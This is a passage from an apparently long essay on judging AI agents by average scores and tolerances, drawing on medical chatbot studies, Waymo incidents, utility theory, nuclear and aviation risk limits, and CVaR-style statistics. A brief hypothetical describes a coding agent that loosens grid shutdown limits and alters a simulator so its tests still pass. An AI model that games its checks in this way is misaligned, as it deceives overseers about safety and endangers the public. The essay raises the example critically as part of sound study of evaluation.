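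Sagawa's team then trained networks to reduce the loss of the worst group, with a penalty for fitting the training data too closely. On the hair task, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% and average accuracy fell to 93.5%. With a tolerance of 0.06, the improved network would fail even though the original would pass.

The improvement doesn't carry over to every field. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tried several such methods on patient subpopulations, and none consistently beat ordinary training on all the data. Some of the groups were so small that the experiments may have missed real differences.

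### Medical advice from chatbots

Recent tests of chatbots show uneven results as well, although they disagree about where the weak spot is. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, asked it how urgently patients in 60 written cases needed care. They presented each case in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. Half of the cases had one correct answer:

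| Correct advice | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |

Overall accuracy on these cases comes to about 66%, so a high average isn't hiding the failures here. In everyday use, though, it easily could hide failures on emergencies. If emergencies made up 2% of the questions, wrong answers to half of them would lower average accuracy by only one percentage point.

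The figure for emergencies also comes from only two scenarios, a severe asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes, each described with and without test results. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of the 128 responses recommended care that was too slow. The emergency failure rate is therefore an average over very different cases, and adding the supplementary responses would reduce it from 52% to 17%.

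*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) raises a separate objection to the test, which forced the chatbot to choose one of four letters, barred it from asking questions and told it to use only the information in the message. These restrictions do not apply when a person uses the service. Ramaswamy's team acknowledge that an open conversation might produce more hedged advice, but they expect real users to describe their symptoms less clearly than the written cases did.

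*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a broader comparison of three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. Each chatbot gave 150 answers, 50 of them on high-risk cases. The percentages show how often the advice matched the reference answer or an acceptable alternative, and the last column is calculated by subtraction.

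| Model | All cases | High-risk cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 84% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 72% | 87% |
| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 62% | 82% |

All three did worse on the high-risk cases, by 7 percentage points for ChatGPT-5.5 and 20 for Grok 4.1. The first column doesn't show this gap.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports the opposite pattern. The six models it tested gave the right advice in 89.11% of cases and generally recognised emergencies well. They mostly erred by confusing patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Half of the 50 written cases were emergencies, so a program that always recommended the emergency department would have scored 50%. On a set with few emergencies, the same program would score close to 0, and the models would probably lose accuracy too, because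 a larger share of the cases would be the kind they confuse.

None of these studies measured how a chatbot performs on the mix of questions that people send. But they show that performance on the most dangerous cases can be better or worse than the average, so an evaluator has to measure both.

### Benchmarks and school buses

The same problem occurs outside medicine. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) used 36 language models to examine 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model, they grouped a benchmark's questions into clusters that the model treated similarly, then measured how evenly its accuracy was spread across the clusters. Their measure, HARMONY, runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that the average is a better summary of the model's performance.

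To test how much clusters of similar questions affected benchmark scores, Uzunoğlu's team removed questions that were too similar to others, so that large clusters counted for less. Average accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, which has medical ones. A model's score on PubMedQA therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the benchmark contains.

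HARMONY is bad at detecting small failing groups, though. It weights each cluster by its size and by how close its accuracy is to the average, then measures how evenly the weight is distributed. Suppose agent B's failures form one cluster with 2% of the questions, and nine equal clusters share the rest. B's HARMONY is about 0.95, compared with about 0.98 for an agent with 98% accuracy in all ten clusters. The two values are close because a cluster that small would have little weight even if its accuracy were average.

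Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 23 incidents in which Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passed school buses, and that schools in Atlanta recorded nine. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week across the United States.

Both statements can be true. If "thousands" means 2,000 a week, a tolerance of 0.02 on these encounters would allow 40 complete failures a week, more than the two districts recorded over several months. These figures aren't enough to calculate the actual failure rate, because the incidents come from two districts and the encounters from the whole country. But they do show that an acceptable average over all driving would reveal almost nothing about school bus encounters, which are a tiny part of it.

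Most of the incidents came after Waymo updated its software in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The American road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had been adequate. Waymo said it had received no citations since March 2026.

Human error contributed to at least one failure. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a taxi that stopped for a bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The employee wrongly answered no, and the taxi drove on. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. An evaluator here needs to treat the whole system as the policy being tested, including the people who advise the car.

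### Finding the subgroup

An evaluator can set a separate pass mark for a subgroup, such as school buses, only after thinking of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding weak subgroups. Experts can list and label important subgroups in advance, but they may leave some out. A reviewer can look for patterns in a program's mistakes, which is how a radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. An algorithm can also group similar images and compare error rates. This worked fairly well on the collapsed lung images, where 84% of the images in a group with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in a group with many. On the bone and joint images, the algorithm found no useful division.

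Many evaluators group cases by what the records contain, such as age, sex or hospital. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that important failures in medical imaging don't always follow these categories. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), one reason is that accuracy can depend on properties of the image signal that nobody records. Automatic grouping may miss these properties too, because it usually relies on the network's own representation of the images, and training encourages the network to ignore such properties.

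Searching many subgroups also creates false alarms. Suppose an agent fails at random in 2% of 1,000 attempts, and an evaluator divides the attempts into 50 subgroups of 20. On average, three of the subgroups will have a failure rate of 10% or more by chance. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) therefore treats the subgroups its search produced, including one with an error rate of 95%, as candidates, not confirmed findings. To confirm a candidate, an evaluator has to fix its definition and then test the agent on new instances from that subgroup.

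## When the average is the right measure, and what it must know about severity

An average permits occasional total failures, but this is a fault only if those failures are worse than their scores imply. Suppose the scores already reflect how bad each result is. Agent B, which fails totally on 2% of instances, is then exactly as good as agent A, which loses 0.02 every time, and an evaluator has no reason to tell them apart. The case for judging a policy by its expected return alone has three premises:

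1. A rational person who chooses between risky prospects maximises expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is.
2. The return of an attempt is its utility.
3. An evaluator should accept a policy if its expected utility is high enough.

If all three are true, the scores already reflect aversion to catastrophe, so a separate penalty for rare disasters would count it twice.

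### How a utility scale includes catastrophe

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard argument for expected utility in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Modern versions assume that a person can compare any two gambles and that their preferences never run in a circle. They also assume that if one outcome lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as the middle outcome. The last condition, called independence, is that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two the person prefers. Anyone who meets all these conditions acts as if they gave every outcome a utility and preferred the gamble with the highest average utility.

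The theory leaves the zero and the unit of the scale open, so we can set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. The person's choices determine the values in between. Suppose a company's owner wants a software agent to update the customer database. Success is 1, and destroying the database with no backup is 0. To find the utility of a harmless failure, in which the agent gives up and leaves the data unchanged, the owner compares it with a gamble that either completes the job or destroys the database. If the owner is indifferent when the chance of destruction is 1 in 1,000, a harmless failure has a utility of 0.999.

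On this scale, destroying the database is as bad as 1,000 harmless failures. An owner who dreads the loss more might accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance of it, which would raise the value of a harmless failure to 0.99999. In both cases, the average needs no correction for catastrophe, because the scale already reflects how much the owner dreads it.

No utility scale can represent the preferences of someone who refuses any chance of catastrophe, however small, for the sake of an ordinary success. If catastrophe is 0 and success is 1, a harmless failure would have to be above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on without end, yet still below 1, and no number meets all those conditions. But few people live this way, since most accept a small risk of death when they cross a busy road to buy milk.

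### Allais's gambles and risk-weighted utility

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais attacked the independence condition with two pairs of gambles.

| Pair | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| I | 100 million francs for certain | 10% chance of 500 million, 89% chance of 100 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| II | 11% chance of 100 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of 500 million, otherwise nothing |

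Many people choose the safer option in pair I and the riskier one in pair II. No set of utilities is consistent with both choices. If nothing has a utility of 0, preferring the certain 100 million means that

u(100) > 0.89 × u(100) + 0.10 × u(500)

which simplifies to 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500). Preferring the riskier option in pair II means exactly the opposite.

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that such people may be perfectly rational. They care about how the chances are spread over the outcomes as well as about the average. In her theory, a gamble with two outcomes has a value of

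u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is a function that describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², a cautious attitude, the value equals the average of the worse of two independent attempts. If 500 million francs has twice the utility of 100 million, this version of r (extended to three outcomes) reproduces both of the common choices.

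It also separates the three agents, even if we take their returns to be utilities:

| Agent | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.98 | 0 + 0.98² × 1 = 0.9604 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.96 + 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.97 |

Defenders of expected utility can reply that Allais described the outcomes too crudely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 100 million is worse than just winning nothing, because it brings regret. If the two outcomes have different utilities, the contradiction disappears. But this reply weakens the theory, because if any feeling about a gamble can count as part of the outcome, almost any pattern of choices is consistent with it.

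A better reply for someone evaluating an agent is that the agent will make many attempts. Over 10,000 attempts, agent A earns exactly 9,800 points and agent B earns 9,800 on average, with a typical deviation of about 14. If we apply r(p) = p² to the total instead of to each attempt, B's value is about 9,792. The gap between the agents falls from almost 0.02 per attempt to less than 0.001, so a cautious evaluator who considers the whole run has little reason to use a measure other than the mean.

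But this works only if losses add up and later successes can offset them. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the company's only database in each attempt. Over 10,000 attempts, the chance that it destroys the database is about 63%. If losing the database closes the company, no later attempts can offset the loss. The evaluator then needs a utility for the whole period of use rather than the average utility of single attempts.

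### When a score is not a utility

In the database example, expected utility favors an agent that usually succeeds over one that always fails harmlessly, provided that the first agent's chance of destroying the database is below 1 in 1,000 and it succeeds the rest of the time. Risk weighting with r(p) = p² only lowers that limit to about 1 in 2,000. By contrast, a scoring rule that gives both kinds of failure a 0 understates the loss from destruction, relative to harmless failure, by a factor of 1,000. For rare disasters, whether the score is a utility therefore matters far more than whether the evaluator is cautious.

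Unlike utilities, ordinary test scores can be the same for a harmless failure and a catastrophic one. If a test checks only whether the requested change is in place, an agent that stops and asks for help gets a 0, and so does an agent that deletes the database. Hernández-Orallo's definition of an ε-acceptable policy takes the returns as given, whether they are test scores or utilities, so the evaluator has to make sure they reflect the severity of each failure.

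A score can also omit harm outside the area it measures. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, Griesmeyer and Okrent's review for the US Department of Energy, gives an example from fossil-fuel power stations. On a scale that counted only local health, building a taller chimney looked better than removing more sulphur from the smoke, because it protected people nearby at a lower cost. But the sulphur dioxide then stayed in the air longer, and more of it turned into sulphate and fell as acid rain far away.

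The obvious remedy, asking people how bad each outcome is and rescaling the returns, is hard to carry out. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that different kinds of harm don't convert easily into one unit such as money, and that the wording and order of survey questions can strongly influence the answers. Experts are also susceptible to error and tend to underestimate risks. The owner of the database may have no firm view on whether the right number is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, but the choice changes the relative weight of a catastrophe tenfold.

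The evaluator also has to imagine the worst possible outcome before choosing the scale. If a destroyed database scores 0, an agent that destroys the databases of ten other companies as well still scores 0, because anything worse than the bottom of the scale counts as 0.

### The rescaling dilemma

Even with the right utilities, a familiar tolerance can produce absurd results. The table compares five agents on a test and on the owner's utility scale. The test scores every failure 0, while the owner's scale scores success 1, a harmless failure 0.999 and a destroyed database 0.

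| Agent | Average with every failure at 0 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails harmlessly | 0 | 0.999 |
| Fails harmlessly in 3% of attempts | 0.97 | 0.99997 |
| Fails harmlessly in 2% of attempts | 0.98 | 0.99998 |
| Destroys the database in 1 attempt in 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| Destroys the database in 2% of attempts | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(Each agent succeeds in all its other attempts.)

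If every failure scores 0, a tolerance of 0.02 rejects the useless agent but accepts one that destroys the database in 2% of its attempts. On the utility scale, the same tolerance accepts all five agents, including the one that never succeeds. A tolerance of 0.1, which Hernández-Orallo uses as his reference value in one discussion, would accept even an agent that destroyed the database in 10% of its attempts.

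To limit harmless failures to 2%, the owner has to lower the tolerance on the utility scale to 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. If c is the share of attempts that destroy the database and h is the share that fail harmlessly, an agent now passes if

c + 0.001 × h ≤ 0.00002

Of the five agents, only the one with 2% harmless failures passes. An agent with 1% harmless failures and one destroyed database in 100,000 attempts would also pass, since each kind of failure uses half the allowance. A passing agent can destroy the database at most once in 50,000 attempts on average.

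So expected utility does handle catastrophe, but only with a pass mark of 0.99998. This number is hard to interpret, and it depends on the exact utility the owner assigns to a harmless failure, which is very hard to judge. If that utility should have been 0.9999, the same pass mark would permit harmless failures in 20% of attempts. The
 difference between a reasonably useful agent and a poor one then appears only in the fifth or sixth decimal place, and a small error in measuring the rate of catastrophes would be larger than that difference.

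The owner can avoid this by setting two limits, for example 2% for harmless failures and 1 in 50,000 for destroyed databases. Separate limits are slightly more lenient than the combined rule, because an agent can reach both at once. But each limit is easy to understand, and the owner can change one without affecting the other.

### Acceptable compared with what?

A pass mark of 0.98 or 0.99998 also doesn't account for what would happen without the agent. Expected utility is a theory of choice between options, so it identifies the best one available, not a level that is good enough. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, point out that people can't avoid risk altogether and can only choose between risks.

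In the database example, the right tolerance depends on what the company would do without the agent. If it would leave the changes undone, the result is the same as a harmless failure, with a utility of 0.999, so the natural tolerance is 0.001. The agent that destroys the database once in 10,000 attempts is then worth using, and the agent that never succeeds is worth exactly as much as no agent. Now suppose the company employs a technician who destroys the database once in 50,000 attempts and otherwise always succeeds, for an average utility of 0.99998. If cost doesn't matter, the tolerance should be 0.00002, and the agent that destroys the database once in 10,000 attempts becomes a bad choice.

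Griesmeyer and Okrent likewise hold that acceptable risk should be judged by comparing alternatives, including the option of building nothing. They warn that strict safety rules can make one technology so expensive that society chooses another that does more harm. There may even be a point beyond which reducing risk further is not useful, because making safety equipment is itself dangerous and additional equipment may prevent no more harm than its production causes.

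Fixed thresholds survive partly because the people who apply them often can't compare alternatives. Griesmeyer and Okrent note that the American nuclear regulator may have had no authority to choose between nuclear power and other sources. Others decided that they wanted a plant, and the regulator then had to decide whether it was safe enough. Companies also need to know in advance what a regulator will require. A fixed threshold meets both needs, but it stands in for a comparison of alternatives, which somebody should still make when setting the threshold.

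### Tolerances that depend on severity

Engineers have long set separate limits for separate kinds of failure. Kaplan and Garrick gave this practice a general form by defining risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet contains a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence, so a risk assessment is a list of what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For the software agent, the list might look like this:

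| Scenario | Likelihood per attempt | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up and changes nothing | 1 in 50 | a technician does the job |
| Deletes a table that has a backup | 1 in 1,000 | a few hours of lost work |
| Deletes the database and its backups | 1 in a million | the company closes |

Expected harm is the sum of each scenario's likelihood multiplied by the size of its consequence. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, accepts this sum as an exact summary of the scenarios but notes that it hides how much each one contributes. With the full list of scenarios, an evaluator can set a tolerance for each one.

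If the severity of a failure can be measured, the tolerated frequency at each severity can be drawn as a line on a graph. In 1967 the British reactor safety expert F. R. Farmer proposed such a line for nuclear accidents. He measured severity by the amount of radioactive iodine released, and the permitted frequency fell as the release grew. Griesmeyer and Okrent report that Farmer's line had a slope of −1.5 on a graph with logarithmic scales, and that later British papers gave it a slope of −1.

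The slope determines how strongly the rule discourages large accidents. With a slope of −1, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare. Frequency multiplied by size stays the same, so each accident on the line makes the same contribution to the expected release. With a slope of −1.5, the larger accident must be about 32 times as rare:

| Size of release | Permitted frequency, slope −1 | Permitted frequency, slope −1.5 | Frequency × size, slope −1.5 |
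|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/10 | about 1/32 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | about 1/32,000 | 0.03 |

A defender of expected utility can accept the steeper line, even though it seems to depart from the average. If a tenfold release is 32 times as bad, because it overwhelms hospitals or makes a city uninhabitable, every accident on the line has the same expected harm. We can't tell from the rule whether its designers disliked risk or thought that harm grows faster than the release. Farmer's scale is consistent with both explanations because it measured iodine, and the harm from a given amount depends on how many people live nearby.

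Modern nuclear guidance has a similar slope. NEI (2019), the American nuclear industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, sets targets for new types of reactor in rem, a unit of radiation dose. Its line passes through these points:

| Dose at the site boundary | Target frequency per plant per year | Frequency × dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rem | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |
| 25 rem | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0025 |
| 750 rem | 1 in 2 million | 0.000375 |

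The slope is about −1.4 between the upper two points and −1.6 between the lower two, close to the slope of Farmer's original line. NEI describes this slope as deliberate risk aversion. Engineers use the line to judge which events matter most and how much safety margin remains. NEI says it should not separate acceptable results from unacceptable ones. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, has endorsed a revised edition of the method as one acceptable approach.

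### Many small allowances

Limiting the frequency of each accident doesn't limit their total frequency. If ten different accidents each occur at the permitted frequency, the total is ten times as high. An analyst could also bring an accident under the limit by dividing it into ten variants, each a tenth as likely. In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Beninson and Lindell therefore warn against reading a limit line as a probability distribution of accidents. Each point on the line is the limit for a single foreseen accident.

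A 1978 Canadian proposal, which Griesmeyer and Okrent describe, dealt with this by requiring applicants to group all accidents by the dose they caused and keep the total frequency in each group below a limit. NEI also sets overall limits. For example, the total frequency of events that expose somebody at the site boundary to more than 0.1 rem may not exceed one per year.

Aviation uses categories instead of a line. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator on the systems of large aeroplanes, gives these limits for each failure condition:

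| Severity | Example of the effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | inconvenience | no limit |
| Minor | physical discomfort for passengers | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | about 1 in a billion |

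Each step down the table from "minor" is 100 times stricter. If a utility scale counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1, a hazardous failure as 0.01, a major one as 0.0001 and a minor one as 0.000001, the limits all allow the same expected loss of one billionth per flight hour. A single average could therefore roughly reproduce the aviation rules, but its pass mark would have about nine nines after the decimal point.

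The figure of 1 in a billion per flight hour came from accident rates and an assumed number of failure conditions, not from an estimate of how bad a crash is. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from failures in the aeroplane's systems. They concluded that such failures on Concorde should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. To make this target manageable, they later assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or 1 in a billion per hour. An aeroplane with 1,000 such conditions, all at the limit, would exceed the intended total tenfold.

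Besides limiting the probability of a catastrophe, aviation regulators require that no single failure can cause one. They also don't accept a calculated probability below the limit as sufficient if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA restricts averaging over time as well. If a fault matters only during landing, a manufacturer may not spread its risk over a ten-hour flight, which would make the risk look ten times smaller. The manufacturer has to calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour.

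IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often equipment that prevents accidents may fail dangerously, with four safety integrity levels. A shutdown system that rarely has to act may fail dangerously in between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of the cases where it is needed at level 1, and in between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 at level 4. Equipment that works continuously may have between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour at level 1, and between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ at level 4. Designers choose the level based on how much the system has to reduce the risk, which depends on both the severity of the accident and how often it would happen without protection.

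Griesmeyer and Okrent describe Bowen's objection to setting stricter limits for worse accidents. Bowen proposed limiting a person's risk of death from one facility to 1 in 100,000 per year. He opposed a lower frequency limit for major disasters because engineers might be unable to achieve it or to show that they had. He preferred to keep the same limit and demand much higher confidence, such as 99%, that the facility met it. He worried that after a disaster nobody could easily tell bad luck from a far too optimistic risk analysis. His point about evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't show that disasters and minor accidents should be equally frequent if engineers can make disasters rarer.

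### Catastrophe as a value between two baselines

Aviation defines catastrophe by its effects, such as several deaths. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) define it without listing effects. They study an agent that pursues a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what its designer wants. The designer's true reward for each outcome lies between −1 and 1, and the definition of catastrophe uses two baselines.

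One baseline is the best expected true reward of an *uninformed policy*, which uses no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay there, which is useless but harmless. The other baseline is the expected true reward when a highly capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. If the same robot were extremely capable and pursued a random goal, it might rearrange the world to suit it, and almost any such world would be bad for people.

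In symbols, V₀ is the value of the best uninformed policy, and V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward from pursuing the best unrelated objective. The designer picks a threshold V† somewhere in the range

V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀

and performance below V† is catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues use an electricity grid as an example. The baseline V₀ is the value of the grid as people run it today. A coding agent that does nothing leaves it there. Another agent, rewarded for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests, might loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This creates a serious risk of a large blackout, even though the agent's score has improved.

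The definition solves part of the rescaling problem. It compares the agent with a harmless alternative, so an agent that merely fails to help is not catastrophic, and an agent with an excellent proxy score can be. It also supports a theorem. If the designer fixes the reward in advance and a sufficiently capable agent maximises it, avoiding catastrophe requires the reward to contain at least

D / p

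bits of information about the designer's wishes. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent can bring about any one outcome, and D measures how far V† is from V̄ + σ̄/2. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.001 and p = 1 in a million, D is about 4 and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. It can be vastly larger when safe outcomes are rarer or each outcome is harder to bring about. In the grid example, Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer might need millions or billions of terabytes.

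The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. People's wishes are more regular than either version assumes, so the true requirement could be much smaller.

The definition measures performance by expected true reward, so it can miss rare failures, as any average can. Suppose V₀ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.3, and an agent earns 0.8 in 99% of attempts but −1, the worst possible reward, in the other 1%. Its expected reward is 0.782, far above the threshold. The agent's performance would count as catastrophic only if the chance of the −1 outcome exceeded about 28%.

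In one part of their analysis, Marklund and colleagues apply the threshold to single outcomes instead. An outcome is then safe if its reward is at least V†, and a random outcome is safe only if this holds with probability 1. That version detects the bad 1%, but it permits no unsafe outcome, however improbable. A limit such as aviation's 1 in a billion falls between the two versions.

The definition also depends on a policy that ignores its surroundings being harmless. This is plausible for the grid, where an agent needs considerable skill to get any change to the software accepted. It is much less plausible for an agent that takes control of an aeroplane in mid-air, where such a policy will probably crash sooner or later. The baseline V₀ would then be terrible too, so a threshold below it might not classify a crash as catastrophic. If V₀ were lower than V̄ + σ̄/2, no threshold would exist.

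## Statistics that could replace the average

Hernández-Orallo noted that an evaluator "could use another statistic" instead of the mean, but did not name one. Researchers in finance, robotics and machine learning use many others. Some of these make agent B, which loses one parcel in fifty, look even better than the mean does.

Like the average, each candidate is a single number that the evaluator calculates from a policy's returns and compares with a limit. The definitions are easiest to follow using a long list of attempts sorted from worst to best.

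- The *minimum* is the first return in the list.
- The 5% *quantile* is the return 5% of the way up the list. Its name in finance, where the list contains losses, is value at risk (VaR).
- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 5% is the mean of all returns up to that point.
- The *failure probability* is the share of the list below a floor f, which the evaluator chooses.
- The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean.
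- The *interquartile mean* is the mean of the middle half of the list, without the worst and best quarters.

| Statistic | Accept the policy if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | mean ≥ 1 − ε | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | minimum ≥ f | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 5% quantile | quantile ≥ f | 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1% quantile | quantile ≥ f | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 |
| CVaR at 5% | CVaR ≥ c | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
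| Probability of a return below 0.5 | probability ≤ δ′ | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Variance | variance ≤ v | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0004 |
| Interquartile mean | interquartile mean ≥ 1 − ε | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |

B's worst 5% of attempts consist of the 2% that fail totally and another 3% that succeed, so its CVaR is (0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 1) / 0.05 = 0.60.

B ranks last on most of these statistics but first on the 5% quantile and the interquartile mean. It fails in only 2% of its attempts, so its failures all fall within the lowest 5% of results, below the quantile, and within the lowest quarter, which the interquartile mean leaves out. They therefore affect neither number. An evaluator who set a pass mark of 0.98 on the 5% quantile would accept A and B and reject C, even though C delivers every parcel.

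The choice of statistic matters much less on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as the dot task, because the failure rate p determines all the statistics. The mean is 1 − p, the variance is p(1 − p), and CVaR at 5% is the larger of 1 − p/0.05 and 0. A pass mark of 0.6 on CVaR accepts exactly the same policies as a pass mark of 0.98 on the mean, so changing the statistic has the same effect as changing the tolerance.

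### Minimum, quantile and failure probability

A limit on the minimum gives the strongest assurance, because no attempt may fall below the floor, but it is often impossible to meet. If one attempt in ten fails by chance whatever the agent does, every policy has a minimum of 0, and any floor above 0 rules out careful policies as well as reckless ones. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, observe that a self-driving car whose goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. They also consider the mean inadequate, since few passengers would be happy to hear that the car, on average, does not crash.

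A quantile lets the evaluator ignore a chosen share of the worst attempts, such as the lowest 5%. Apart from ties, requiring the 5% quantile to be at least f is the same as requiring at most 5% of attempts to return less than f. A quantile rule is therefore equivalent to a limit on the failure probability, which roboticists call a chance constraint.

The weakness of this rule is that it doesn't matter how bad the results below the floor are. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two sets of costs, where lower is better:

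| Probability | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 40% | 2 | 1.99 |
| 20% | 3 | 10 billion |

Setting aside the worst 30% of outcomes, the first option has a value at risk of 2 and the second 1.99, so a rule that minimizes value at risk would select the second. CVaR at 30% is about 2.67 for the first option and 6.7 billion for the second. Returns between 0 and 1 can't differ this much, but outcomes as different as a late parcel and a burnt-down depot may both fall at the bottom of the scale.

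A quantile rule also lets a developer give up on some instances entirely. An agent that loses every parcel to 4.9% of addresses and delivers the rest perfectly has a 5% quantile of 1. Its mean is 0.951, so the original rule with a tolerance of 0.02 would reject it.

### Variance

A limit on variance could detect B, which has the highest variance possible for a policy with a mean of 0.98. But it is useful only alongside a limit on the mean, because an agent that loses every parcel has a variance of 0.

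Variance also penalises unusually good results. If A improved so that half its parcels scored 1 instead of 0.98, its variance would rise from 0 to 0.0001. Very rare failures barely affect variance. An agent that is perfect except for one total failure in every 10,000 attempts has a variance of about 0.0001, a quarter of C's. A strict limit on variance would favour this agent over one that never loses anything.

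Roboticists often add the variance, sometimes weighted, to the expected cost. In another of Majumdar and Pavone's examples, a robot faces four equally likely disturbances. One controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the other has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, compared with about 3.44 for the second. The robot would choose the second controller because the first controller's cost of 1 increases its variance.

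Semi-variance (0.0192 for B and 0.0002 for C) avoids most of this problem by counting only deviations below the mean. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) compares nine measures of spread as penalties in training. The variance-based measures made policy updates unstable, while CVaR deviation and Gini deviation gave consistent results. CVaR deviation is the mean minus CVaR (0.38 for B and 0.02 for C), and Gini deviation is based on the difference between two randomly chosen returns. A measure that works badly as a training penalty could still work in an acceptance test, though.

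### The interquartile mean

The interquartile mean became popular as a solution to a different problem. Researchers in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, usually compare training methods with only 3 to 10 runs per task because each run takes a lot of computation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) showed how unreliable such comparisons are by running five methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and drawing small samples of those runs to see how much the results changed.

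The mean over games was a poor summary because one game could dominate it. On a scale where 1 is human performance, some methods scored above 50 on a single game. The median avoids this, but it needed roughly 50 to 100 runs to be reliable, and it stays the same even if nearly half of the games score zero. The interquartile mean is less sensitive to extreme scores than the mean and needs fewer runs than the median. It is still used, for example in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

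The interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the returns and averages the rest, is a sensible way to estimate how well a training method typically works, but a bad way to decide whether to accept a policy. When returns lie between 0 and 1, no very high score can inflate the average, so there is little reason to drop the best quarter. The worst quarter contains the failures the evaluator is looking for. An agent that loses a quarter of its parcels and delivers the rest perfectly has an interquartile mean of 1.

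Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the optimality gap, which measures how far scores fall short of a target. With returns between 0 and 1 and a target of 1, the optimality gap is 1 minus the mean. Requiring the gap to be at most ε gives Hernández-Orallo's definition again.

### CVaR and the worst subgroup

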